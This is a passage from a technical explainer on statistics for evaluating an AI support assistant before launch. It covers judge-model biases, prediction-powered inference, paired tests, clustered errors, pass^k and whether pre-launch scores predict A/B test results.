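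The remedy is to label replies from both versions and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each. Ruling out small differences between the versions' error rates is expensive. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting a three-point difference in a sensitivity of around 90% takes about 1,600 good replies from each version. A few hundred labels are enough to rule out a large difference, but not to confirm that a judged gain of one or two points is real.

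### Position, length and a judge's own style

A judge's accuracy can differ between two versions if it reacts to something other than quality, such as the order of two replies it compares side by side. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first reply's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, which means Qwen picked the reply in one position about 69% of the time.

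Running a judge twice doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bias was 12.5 points, both scored above 0.95 for consistency when they graded the same pairs again. The usual fix is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. The bias may also be fading. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that five judge models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when the replies swapped places.

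The evidence on length is less clear. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, though they used only one rubric. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer replies, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can also read images and found them even more susceptible to length than to order.

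Lukassen and colleagues point out that padding may raise a judge's score for a reply by making it seem thorough, or lower the score by making it seem long-winded, so they tested padding on both the better and the worse reply. Either bias could affect a launch decision. For example, a judge biased toward brevity would score a candidate lower for giving longer explanations, even if customers wanted the detail.

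Typed decision models are a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. In one test, they were 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models, but a typical one's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better reply was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Such a judge would be a poor choice for grading a support assistant that apologises a lot.

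Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026), is probably the most worrying bias when a candidate uses a new model. If the shop switches to the model that also acts as the judge, the judge may become more lenient towards the candidate but not the current version. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to give their own answers higher scores. In *Judging the Judges*, though, models didn't consistently prefer answers from their own family. According to hamel.dev, using the same model to write and grade the answers is usually fine if its verdicts match human labels, because a narrow pass/fail check leaves less room for taste. That seems reasonable for a new system prompt, but for a new model the shop should compare the verdicts with human labels on both versions.

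### Using a few human labels to correct many grades

Prediction-powered inference combines a small sample of human labels with a judge's verdicts on a much larger set of replies. The team measures how far the judge's pass rate is from the human one on the labelled sample, then subtracts that gap from the judge's pass rate on the full set:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's rate on all replies} - (\text{judge's rate} - \text{human rate on the labelled sample})$$

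Suppose the judge passes 84% of 5,000 replies. People grade a random 200 of them and pass 78%, while the judge passes 85% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is seven percentage points too high on the sample, so subtracting seven points from 84% gives an estimate of 77% for the full set.

The method is more precise than human labels alone if the judge and the people usually agree. If they disagree on 18 of the 200 replies, with the judge passing 16 that people fail and failing two that people pass, the margin of error is about 4.2 points, compared with 5.7 for the 200 human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 380 human labels. If they disagreed on 30 replies, with the same seven-point gap between their pass rates, the margin would be 5.4 points and the judge would hardly be worth using.

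A refinement called PPI++, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as adjusting how much the predictions contribute, handles poor judges better. It starts from the human pass rate and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the judge's rates on the full set and the sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all replies} - \text{judge's rate on the sample})$$

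At $\lambda = 1$ this is the basic method. The software picks the value of $\lambda$ that gives the smallest margin of error, so if the judge is useless, $\lambda$ falls to about zero and the estimate relies on the shop's human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also describes the older correction, which uses sensitivity and specificity. Fiedler reports that PPI++ was more precise in the paper's comparison of the two methods.

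Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the older correction, because prediction-powered inference can give wrong estimates if the labelled replies are not typical of the full set. If the shop labelled mostly complaints, for example, the sample would contain far more bad replies than the full set, and the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades would be different. The older correction still works then, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Fiedler's results show that relying on this condition is risky when the sets come from different models.

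For a launch decision, the shop can mostly avoid this choice by drawing a fresh random sample of each version's replies. It would have people grade both samples without knowing which version wrote each reply, then correct each pass rate separately. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8.

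## How many prompts and repetitions does a fair comparison need?

Even with a perfect grader, a pass rate depends partly on chance, because the team could have chosen different cases and the model could have sampled different tokens in each trial. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a prompt-level test as an experiment whose units are the test cases, so fifty cases run ten times each count as 50 units, not 500. The suite is a sample from a much larger population of possible cases, and the aim is to estimate how the candidate would do on all of them.

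### Variation between cases and between trials

Each case has a true pass rate $p_i$, the share of trials that would pass if the shop could run it for ever. It might be 95% for the opened kettle and 40% for a gift without a receipt. Let $B$ be the variance of these rates from case to case. Trials of a single case vary too, with variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and $W$ is the average of that over all cases. If the shop runs $n$ cases $K$ times each, the variance of its average pass rate is

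$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nK}$$

Adding cases shrinks both terms, but adding trials per case shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, the true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so $B = 1/12$ and $W = 1/6$. Running each case twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

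With 50 such cases, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 7.1 percentage points with one trial per case and 4.5 with ten. If the shop instead ran 500 different cases once each, it would use the same 500 conversations as ten trials of 50 cases, but the standard error would be 2.2 points.

A team that treats its 500 trials of 50 cases as independent will report a standard error of 2.2 points when the right figure is 4.5. It can avoid this by calculating one pass rate per case and taking the standard error from the spread of those 50 rates, which already reflects variation both between cases and between trials of the same case. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and got a standard error of 7.3 points when they kept the trials grouped by task, but 2.5 when they pooled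 them. Large underestimates may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

The first term drops out if the shop doesn't want to generalise. A regression suite may only have to show that the candidate still handles these particular 50 cases, so only the variation between trials matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to a driving theory test with published questions. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for reporting only this part of the error, because most people use a benchmark to judge an ability rather than performance on its specific questions.

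Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between trials. Suppose the test consists of true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token, again with pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, questions with a pass rate above 50% always pass and the rest always fail, so $B$ rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one trial is the same as before, but extra trials can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. If the pass rates were spread evenly from 33% to 100%, it would rise from 67% to 75%. The shop would also be testing the assistant at a different setting from the one customers get, unless it runs the live assistant at temperature zero too.

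### Running both versions on the same cases

In an A/B test, nobody can see how the same customer would have fared with the other version. A prompt-level test can run both versions on every case, and this makes a comparison much more precise. Suppose the shop runs 400 cases once on each version:

| | Current version passes | Current version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate passes | 256 | 40 |
| Candidate fails | 24 | 80 |

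The candidate passes 296 cases (74%) and the current version 280 (70%), a gain of 4 points. If the two versions had run on separate sets of 400 cases, the standard error of that gain would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26 + 0.70 \times 0.30}{400}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval would run from −2.2 to 10.2, which includes zero.

In the paired analysis, each case gets a difference $d_i$: +1 if only the candidate passes, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 if they agree. The average is still 0.04. Its standard error is

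$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{40+24}{400} - 0.04^2}{400}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

so the interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9 and excludes zero. The 336 cases on which the versions agree no longer add noise. In the unpaired calculation, the candidate might have done better only because it got an easier set of cases, and the standard error has to allow for that. The shop would need about 1,000 cases per version to get the same precision without pairing.

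The paired result is still borderline. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 64 disagreements. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 24 would occur 6.0% of the time. A variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, gives 4.6%. So the gain is significant at the 5% level with mid-p but not without it. The shop's decision shouldn't depend on which version of the test its software uses.

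Wang measured paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one trial per case, the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one version's pass rate. This approximation works reasonably well here, where one version's standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/400}$, or 2.3 points.

Pairing also shows which cases got worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. On 104 banking-support tasks, the average pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but it fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops were due to chance. Of the 97 tasks whose pass rate changed in either direction, only 46 changed by more than chance would easily explain.

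When each case has several trials, the difference on a case can take values other than +1, 0 and −1. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for such data. The test ranks the cases by how much their number of successes changed, then compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. A case that goes from one success in three trials to two counts in the candidate's favour, even though the candidate still doesn't pass it reliably.

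### Choosing the number of cases and trials

The sample-size rule for A/B tests has a simpler form here, because there is one sample of differences instead of two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the 5% level, the shop needs

$$n = \frac{7.84\,V}{d^2}$$

cases, where $V$ is the variance of the differences $d_i$. In the example, $V$ is 0.158, so detecting a gain of 4 points takes about 780 cases, and detecting 2 points takes about 3,100. With 400 cases, the shop had only about an even chance of getting a significant result from a true gain of 4 points.

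Large effects need far fewer cases. If a change fixes 35% of cases and breaks 5%, the gain is 30 points, $V$ is 0.31, and about 27 cases are enough. This is why Anthropic can recommend 20 to 50 cases for an assistant in early development. Miller concludes that a new public test should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The variance in that example should be 1/12 rather than the stated 1/9, which lowers the number to about 730, but the general scale is right.

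To decide how many trials to run, the shop has to know how much of $V$ comes from luck in the trials. It can find out by running the current version twice on the same cases. (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly compares two samples from the same model.) Suppose the two runs disagree on 48 of the 400 cases, or 12%. Only luck differed between the runs, so it contributes about 0.12 of the 0.158. The remaining 0.038 comes from cases on which one version is really better.

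With ten trials of each version on the same cases, the variance falls to $0.038 + 0.12/10 = 0.050$. The standard error drops from 2.0 points to 1.1, and the smallest gain the shop can reliably detect drops from 5.6 points to 3.1.

Extra trials often help a comparison more than they help a single pass rate. Two similar versions tend to fail on the same cases, so pairing them, or comparing them case by case, removes most of the variation between cases. It leaves the variation between trials, which extra trials reduce. Wang found this pattern in most of the tests examined. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduced that to 8 points, and pairing with many trials per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4.

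Cost matters too. If preparing a case costs $a$ and one trial of both versions costs $b$, the most precise result for a fixed budget comes from running each case about

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b} \times \frac{\text{variance from trials}}{\text{variance from cases}}}$$

times. The ratio of variances in the example is about 3. If an expert has to write and check each case, so that a case costs fifty times as much as a trial, the answer is 12 or 13 trials. If cases come from the logs almost for free and cost no more than a trial, it is about two, and the rest of the budget should go on new cases.

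### Cases from the same source

All of this assumes the cases are independent. Suppose the shop's 400 cases come from 40 logged conversations, with ten starting points in each. If the candidate handles one customer's odd phrasing badly, it may fail several of that customer's ten cases for the same reason.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It adds up the deviations within each cluster $c$ before squaring them:

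$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

If the deviations within a conversation tend to have the same sign, they add up and the clustered standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. In its summary of Miller's paper, Anthropic recommends clustering by whatever unit the team drew at random, which here is the conversation.

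The size of the correction depends on how alike the cases in a cluster are. With $m$ cases per cluster and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, called the design effect. A correlation of only 0.1 between the shop's ten cases per conversation would give a factor of 1.9. The standard error would rise from 2.0 to 2.7 points, and the interval would run from −1.4 to 9.4, so the gain would no longer be significant. In Miller's measurements, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.1 times on another reading test.

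Variants of one template are especially repetitive. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 arithmetic problems from a benchmark that creates many versions of each problem by changing its details. When all 100 problems came from different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. A shop that asks a language model for ten versions of the kettle case, with new names and prices, would probably see a similar effect. Cases that share only a broad setting can be less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only about 0.03.

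Clustered methods also need a reasonable number of clusters, because they estimate the variation between sources from the sources in the test. When Qiu resampled whole sources, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project. Qiu got better coverage, between 93% and 98%, by estimating the correlation from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. If the shop has results from past versions, it would do better to use them to estimate the correlation.

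### Small suites

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many suites are too small for the theorem to apply. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true pass rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller suites did worse. If a version passes all 20 of its cases, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the version is certain never to fail.

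They recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method first treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After $S$ passes in $N$ cases, the pass rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+N-S$. For 20 passes out of 20, both methods put the lower limit at about 84%.

The best method for paired comparisons is less settled. Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model of the two versions' joint results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested that model against alternatives on suites of under 100 cases. It found that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives, and was much faster to compute. This method adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the data, then applies nearly the same formula as above.

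Suppose the candidate fixes four of 50 cases and breaks none. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight. The ordinary paired interval still excludes zero, running from 0.5 to 15.5 points. The Bonett–Price interval runs from −1.3 to 16.7, which reflects the evidence more fairly. Arawjo also strongly advises against the bootstrap, which resamples the cases thousands of times and uses the spread of the results as the interval. On paired pass/fail data, no version of it reached its stated coverage, even with 100 cases.

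Bayesian methods can also estimate the probability that the candidate is better, which is what the team is likely to ask. For the 40 wins and 24 losses in the larger example, that probability is about 98% if every possible win rate was equally plausible beforehand. This is probably too high, because most product changes have little or no effect, and a prior that reflected this would give a lower figure.

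Evaluators can also use results from the rest of the suite to estimate a single case's pass rate. If a case has passed all three of its trials, its observed pass rate is 100%, while the rest of the suite may average 70%. The hierarchical model in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) estimates a value in between, which moves closer to the case's own result as the case gets more trials. The remaining uncertainty determines when to stop. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) goes further by choosing which prompt to run next. In its four case studies, this took fewer trials than running every prompt equally often.

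### Comparing many candidates

A team can easily test twenty system prompts at the prompt level, but the one that scores highest will look better than it is. Even if all twenty were only as good as the current version, the top scorer on the 400 cases would typically appear two or three points ahead of it.

The simplest correction is again to divide the 5% threshold by twenty, but Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest of the twenty p-values with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, uses Holm's method with McNemar's test across 36 comparisons. If the shop's 4-point gain were the best of twenty results, its p-value of about 0.05 would be far too high to pass the first threshold of 0.0025.

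Both corrections are stricter than they need to be when every candidate runs on the same cases, because errors in the comparisons then tend to occur together. The Romano–Wolf procedure, which Arawjo recommends for suites of at least 30 cases, estimates this dependence from the data. Making fewer comparisons also helps. With eight models and five prompts each, testing every pair of model-prompt combinations takes 780 comparisons, but testing each combination against the current version takes at most 40. The shop can also pick a winner on one set of cases and test it on fresh ones, which leaves only one comparison to judge.

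### Passing once and passing every time

The average pass rate, or pass@1, estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Two other measures describe several attempts at the same case. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For a case with a true pass rate $p$ and independent trials,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

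An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 98% chance of passing at least one of three, but only a 42% chance ($0.75^3$) of passing all three.

The 42% holds only if every case has a pass rate of 75%. If three quarters of the cases always pass and the rest always fail, the average is still 75%, but so is the probability of three passes in a row. The team therefore has to calculate pass^k for each case and then average. Simply raising a case's observed pass rate to the power $k$ gives too high an answer on average, because it can count the same lucky trial more than once. If $c$ of $N$ trials passed, an unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials in which every trial passed:

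$$\widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

With six passes in eight trials and $k = 3$, this is 20/56, or 36%.

The gap between the two measures can be large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average pass rate but second on pass^20. These pass^20 figures use the simple power formula, so they are probably too high. For example, GPT-5.2 has a reported pass^20 of 11.8%, but it passed all 20 trials on 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

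Pass@k suits a product that can make several attempts and recognise a good one. A programming assistant can write five versions of a function and keep the one that passes the project's tests, and a person can choose among five slogans. The shop's assistant can't choose among several refunds after issuing them. Anthropic recommends pass^k for customer-facing agents, which people expect to work every time. But a customer who wants one refund makes one attempt, so pass@1 measures the share of customers the assistant serves properly. Pass^k is a better measure of how dependably the assistant handles a given kind of request, which matters most to someone who uses the product every day.

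Comparing these measures can also show how a change affected the model. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, fine-tuning raised the average pass rate but made no significant difference to pass@5 or pass@20. The model had mostly become more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do.

Both formulas assume that trials are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs can share hidden conditions, such as the state of a cache. For example, a slow payment service could make all of Tuesday's trials fail, so three trials run on the same day would succeed or fail together more often than the formulas predict. Spreading the trials over several days would make this dependence visible.

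### Faults that did not occur

Suppose the candidate never refunds the wrong customer's order in 1,000 independent trials. If the true rate of wrong refunds were $p$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%. In general, the bound after $n$ trials without a failure is roughly $3/n$. At 40,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean 120 wrong refunds, so the shop might want a much lower bound. A bound of 0.01% would require about 30,000 trials without a failure.

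The bound is much weaker if the trials aren't independent. Many faults come from a particular situation, such as two customers having the same name, and happen nearly every time it arises. If the 1,000 trials are 20 runs of 50 cases, the shop has tried only 50 situations, and the bound on the share of situations that trigger the fault is about 6%. The bound is weaker still if the grader misses some faults.

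### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The team can find such faults more efficiently by writing cases in which they are likely than by running thousands of ordinary refunds. For example, two customers might both be called Maria Silva, or a customer might quote a neighbour's order number. If the candidate fails 30 of 100 such cases, the shop has found something to fix. But the 30% doesn't estimate how many real customers will have a problem, even among those who share a name, because the team chose the cases for their difficulty.

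To estimate how often the fault will occur, the hard cases have to come from real conversations by a known rule. The shop could sort its logs into ordinary conversations and hard ones, such as those that involve more than one order, and draw cases at random from each group. Suppose 3% of conversations are hard, and the suite has 300 hard cases and 100 ordinary ones. The candidate passes 70% of the first and 95% of the second, for a total of 76%. Weighting each group by its share of real use, as before, gives

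$$0.03 \times 0.70 + 0.97 \times 0.95 = 94.3\%$$

The standard error of this estimate is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if all 400 cases had been a simple random sample. Nearly all of the error comes from the 100 ordinary cases, because they represent 97% of customers. A suite that is good at finding faults can therefore still give an imprecise estimate of the overall pass rate.

Weighting can reverse a comparison. If a candidate gains 10 points on the hard cases and loses 1 point on the ordinary ones, it is 7 points ahead on this suite but 0.7 points behind in real use. The shop might still prefer it if failures on the hard cases are much more serious, but it should know that the candidate scores lower overall in real use.

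Weighting can't correct for conversations that had no chance of being selected. Qiu simulated tests that picked software projects with equal probability, then picked tasks within them. The average scores came out 3 to 4 points too low because small projects counted for too much. Weighting by difficulty removed most of the error. But when a test took 40 tasks from a single project, nine of the 12 projects were too small to be picked, and no set of weights could guarantee an unbiased score for the whole benchmark.

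### What the interval covers

The interval from 0.1 to 7.9 points covers the chance variation in cases and trials that the shop would see if it drew another 400 cases in the same way and ran them with the same simulated customer and grader. It does not account for any bias towards the candidate's style in the judge model's scores. Arawjo warns against ever running significance tests on uncorrected judge scores, and shows how a judge in "substantial agreement" with people could produce a highly significant difference where none exists.

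The interval also leaves out any mismatch between the suite and what the shop's customers really ask about.

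## Do better scores before launch predict better results with users?

Suppose the shop has checked its judge, run enough cases and found that the candidate scores four points higher than the current version. The suite only scores answers, so the shop still doesn't know whether fewer customers will write in again, which an A/B test would measure. But it can check whether changes in the test score before past launches predicted the treatment effects on the online metric in the A/B tests. If they usually did, the four-point gain is evidence that the candidate will improve that metric too.

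### Evidence about changes

Teams usually check whether the judge agrees with people about individual replies, or whether the test ranks different models the way people do, rather than whether better scores predict better results with users. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that neither check shows whether a change's score is enough to justify launching it. The shop's judge could match its staff on the tone of every reply, but customers might not care about tone. A test can also rank a strong model above a weak one and still not show which of two system prompts will serve customers better.

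Medicine has long had a similar problem with surrogates, measures that researchers use in place of the outcome of interest because they are quicker or cheaper to obtain. Patients with better blood-test results may live longer, but a drug that improves the results won't necessarily prolong anyone's life.

The shop could make the same mistake with clear replies. Suppose two candidates each raise the clarity score by five points. One explains more clearly how to return a parcel, so fewer customers write in again. The other explains the restocking fee more clearly, so more customers write in to dispute it. Clarity causes the whole effect in both cases, but the shop can't tell from a five-point gain whether contacts will rise or fall. Schultzberg proves that this can happen even if, in every A/B test, the change affects customers only through the score. The shop needs trial-level surrogacy, meaning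 that across comparable changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on the online metric.

### How noise hides a relationship

For each past change, the effects on the test score and on users are both estimated, and noise in either estimate makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg's worked example is a support assistant with a log of 200 past changes. The true effects on the test score have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the test measures each with a standard error of 1 point. The true effects on the share of problems resolved have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the A/B test measures each with a standard error of 0.3 points. If the assistant resolves 70% of problems, an A/B test needs about 47,000 customers in each group to reach that standard error.

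Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in true online effects that a straight-line prediction from the true score effects would explain. The value that the team calculates from its log is smaller:

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 1^2} \times \frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \times R^2 = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times R^2$$

Each fraction is the share of the observed variation that is real. If the true $R^2$ is 0.6, the value calculated from the log is 0.24, and the team might give up on a useful test. With the shop's usual 20,000 customers per group, the calculated value would be only about 0.14.

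The team can correct for the noise by using the standard error of each estimate to calculate the average noise variance, then subtracting it from the observed variances before calculating $R^2$. The covariance between the two measurements needs no correction as long as their errors are unrelated. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements, the uncorrected $R^2$ averaged 0.13 and the corrected one averaged 0.53. The corrected figure was still typically off by about 0.17.

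The errors are unrelated only if the two measurements come from different data. If the shop instead had its judge score the same conversations that the A/B test measured, an unlucky batch of customers could lower both figures. When the errors had a correlation of 0.3, a true $R^2$ of 0.60 came out as 0.86.

### When a score can replace an A/B test

Once the team has estimated the relationship, it can calculate how likely a new change is to help. In the worked case, the average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05. For a candidate whose measured score gain is $x$ points, the predicted online effect is

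$$0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5)$$

and the true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, if the effects follow bell curves. A gain of 2 points predicts an online improvement of 0.19 points, but leaves a 19% chance that the candidate does no good or makes things worse.

Schultzberg's rule ships a candidate without an A/B test if the chance of harm is at most 10%, which requires the pre-launch score to rise by at least 2.94 points. It rejects a candidate if the chance of a benefit is at most 10%, which requires the score to fall by at least 3.02 points. The rule ships 14% of candidates, rejects 6%, and sends the remaining 80% to an A/B test.

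Even if the relationship were strong enough to give an $R^2$ of 0.9, the rule would settle only 43% of changes. With an $R^2$ of 0.3, it would settle 3%. Running enough extra test cases to halve the test's standard error lowers the threshold for shipping from 2.94 to 2.36 points, but extra cases can't remove the variation in online effects that the score doesn't explain.

Any fault in the log also carries over to the rule. In simulations with 100 past changes and a 5% limit on the share of launches that don't help, one log in five produced a rule that exceeded the limit. When one change in five came from an unidentified group with a weak link between score and outcome, 26% of launches failed to help, compared with a limit of 10%.

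A score too weak to replace an A/B test can still help teams choose which changes to test. In the worked case, about 57% of all changes truly help users, compared with about 81% of those with an above-average test score. If the true $R^2$ were only 0.1, the second figure would still be about 66%, even though the threshold for shipping without an A/B test would rise to nearly 9 points, which hardly any change would reach. Better selection is especially useful when A/B tests rarely find an improvement. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests lead to a shipped improvement, and recommends running the prompt-level tests first.

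### Clear headlines and clicks

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a news site that tested several headlines for the same article on random visitors. According to Persson and colleagues, the public archive holds 32,487 such tests from January 2013 to April 2015. Many were small, and *LOLA* (2024) reports that the average version had 3,569 views and 54 clicks, and that Upworthy did not calculate beforehand how many views a test needed. At that size, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 0.29 percentage points, compared with an average click rate of only 1.52%.

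Schultzberg used part of the archive to test whether clearer headlines earned more clicks. Dropping tests affected by a known randomisation fault and requiring a minimum number of views left 183 headline changes, each from a different test. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, rated every headline five times on how clearly it told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to force a click.

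After correction for noise, the scores explained almost none of the variation in click effects ($R^2$ = 0.023). Noise can't explain this weak relationship, since about 93% of the variation in the scores and 74% of the variation in the click effects was real. At the 10% limit, the rule required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship a headline, so it sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

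The judge probably scored headlines on different qualities from the ones that made readers click. A headline that leaves something out can attract clicks because it is unclear. The judge may have measured clarity very well, but one that predicted how curious readers would be might have done much better. The result is weak evidence about test suites for assistants, where the criteria are usually closer to what users want. It does show that the rule can fail safely, because every decision depended on the A/B test when the score had no predictive value.

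### Why some launches still need an A/B test

Suppose the shop's score proves reliable, and the shop starts shipping every candidate that gains at least 2.94 points without A/B testing it first. It then gets no online results for the highest-scoring candidates. If such large gains stop helping customers, the remaining A/B tests will hardly show it, because they cover only candidates with middling scores.

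Developers who keep editing a prompt until the judge scores it highly can easily, over time, end up with phrases that raise the score but that customers don't like. Schultzberg simulated a product where, partway through its life, score gains beyond 2 points began to make the online result worse. The launch rule still approved about 19 of every 150 candidates, and 31% of those launches failed to help, three times the limit the rule was meant to guarantee. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

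A team can solve this with random audits, in which it runs A/B tests on some of the candidates it would otherwise ship on their score alone. It can launch each candidate immediately and keep a small share of customers on the old version, so the audit uses some traffic but doesn't delay the launch. The choice of candidates has to be random because if the team audited only the launches it had doubts about, the results would not represent the rest.

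In the worked case, audited launches should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. A clearly lower average means the relationship between scores before launch and results with users has weakened. When the simulated team audited 40% of these launches, it detected this in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the change began. Unhelpful launches after the change fell from 59 to 23 per run.

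### Pooling different kinds of change

A team may put every past change in its log to make it longer, but this can create a relationship between score and online effect that doesn't exist for any one kind of change. Suppose the shop's log contains prompt edits and model upgrades, and the score doesn't predict the online effect within either group. Upgrades tend to raise both the score and the resolution rate, while edits tend to do little for either. A plot of all the changes then shows two clouds, one low on both measures and one high on both, and a line through them slopes upwards.

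Schultzberg gives a simple formula for this. If the effects within each kind of change have a standard deviation of 1 on both measures, and the centres of the two clouds lie $d$ above and $d$ below the overall average on both, then

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = \left(\frac{d^2}{1 + d^2}\right)^2$$

With $d = 3$, the pooled $R^2$ is 0.81, although it is zero within each kind of change. The shop would learn from this log that upgrades are better than edits, but not which edit to choose. Teams therefore have to define the kinds of change before they look at the results, and estimate the relationship separately for each.

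### Meta's 489 comparisons

The largest published check on a chat assistant comes from Meta. In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared predictions with A/B results for 489 pairs of versions from 27 experiments. Each candidate generated replies in a fixed set of 4,832 conversations. The classifier mentioned earlier, which predicts whether a user will start a new session within six hours, then scored the replies. The raw score is the candidate's average minus the control's.

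The full predictor combines the raw score with three other facts available before launch. One is the model tier, which records whether the candidate's model is in a higher capability class than the control's, a lower one or the same one. The researchers fitted the weights to past experiments and then froze them, so later experiments could test the predictor fairly.

The outcome was engagement over seven days. The predictor makes a call, up or down, when its interval excludes zero, and otherwise abstains. A call is correct if the A/B test finds a significant effect in the same direction. Precision is the share of calls that are correct, and recall is the share of significant online effects that the predictor called correctly. F1 combines the two:

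$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct calls}}{\text{calls} + \text{significant online effects}}$$

In the last batch of 113 comparisons, the A/B tests found 68 significant effects. The frozen predictor predicted 75, of which 58 were correct, so its F1 was $116/143$, or 81.1%. The other 17 were cases where the A/B tests found no significant effect, and none of the 75 predictions were in the wrong direction. The raw score had an F1 of only 34.3%, and 31 of its 72 predictions were in the wrong direction.

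The results depend heavily on whether the two versions use models from the same tier:

| Comparisons | Number | F1, raw score | F1, frozen predictor | Wrong-direction calls, raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
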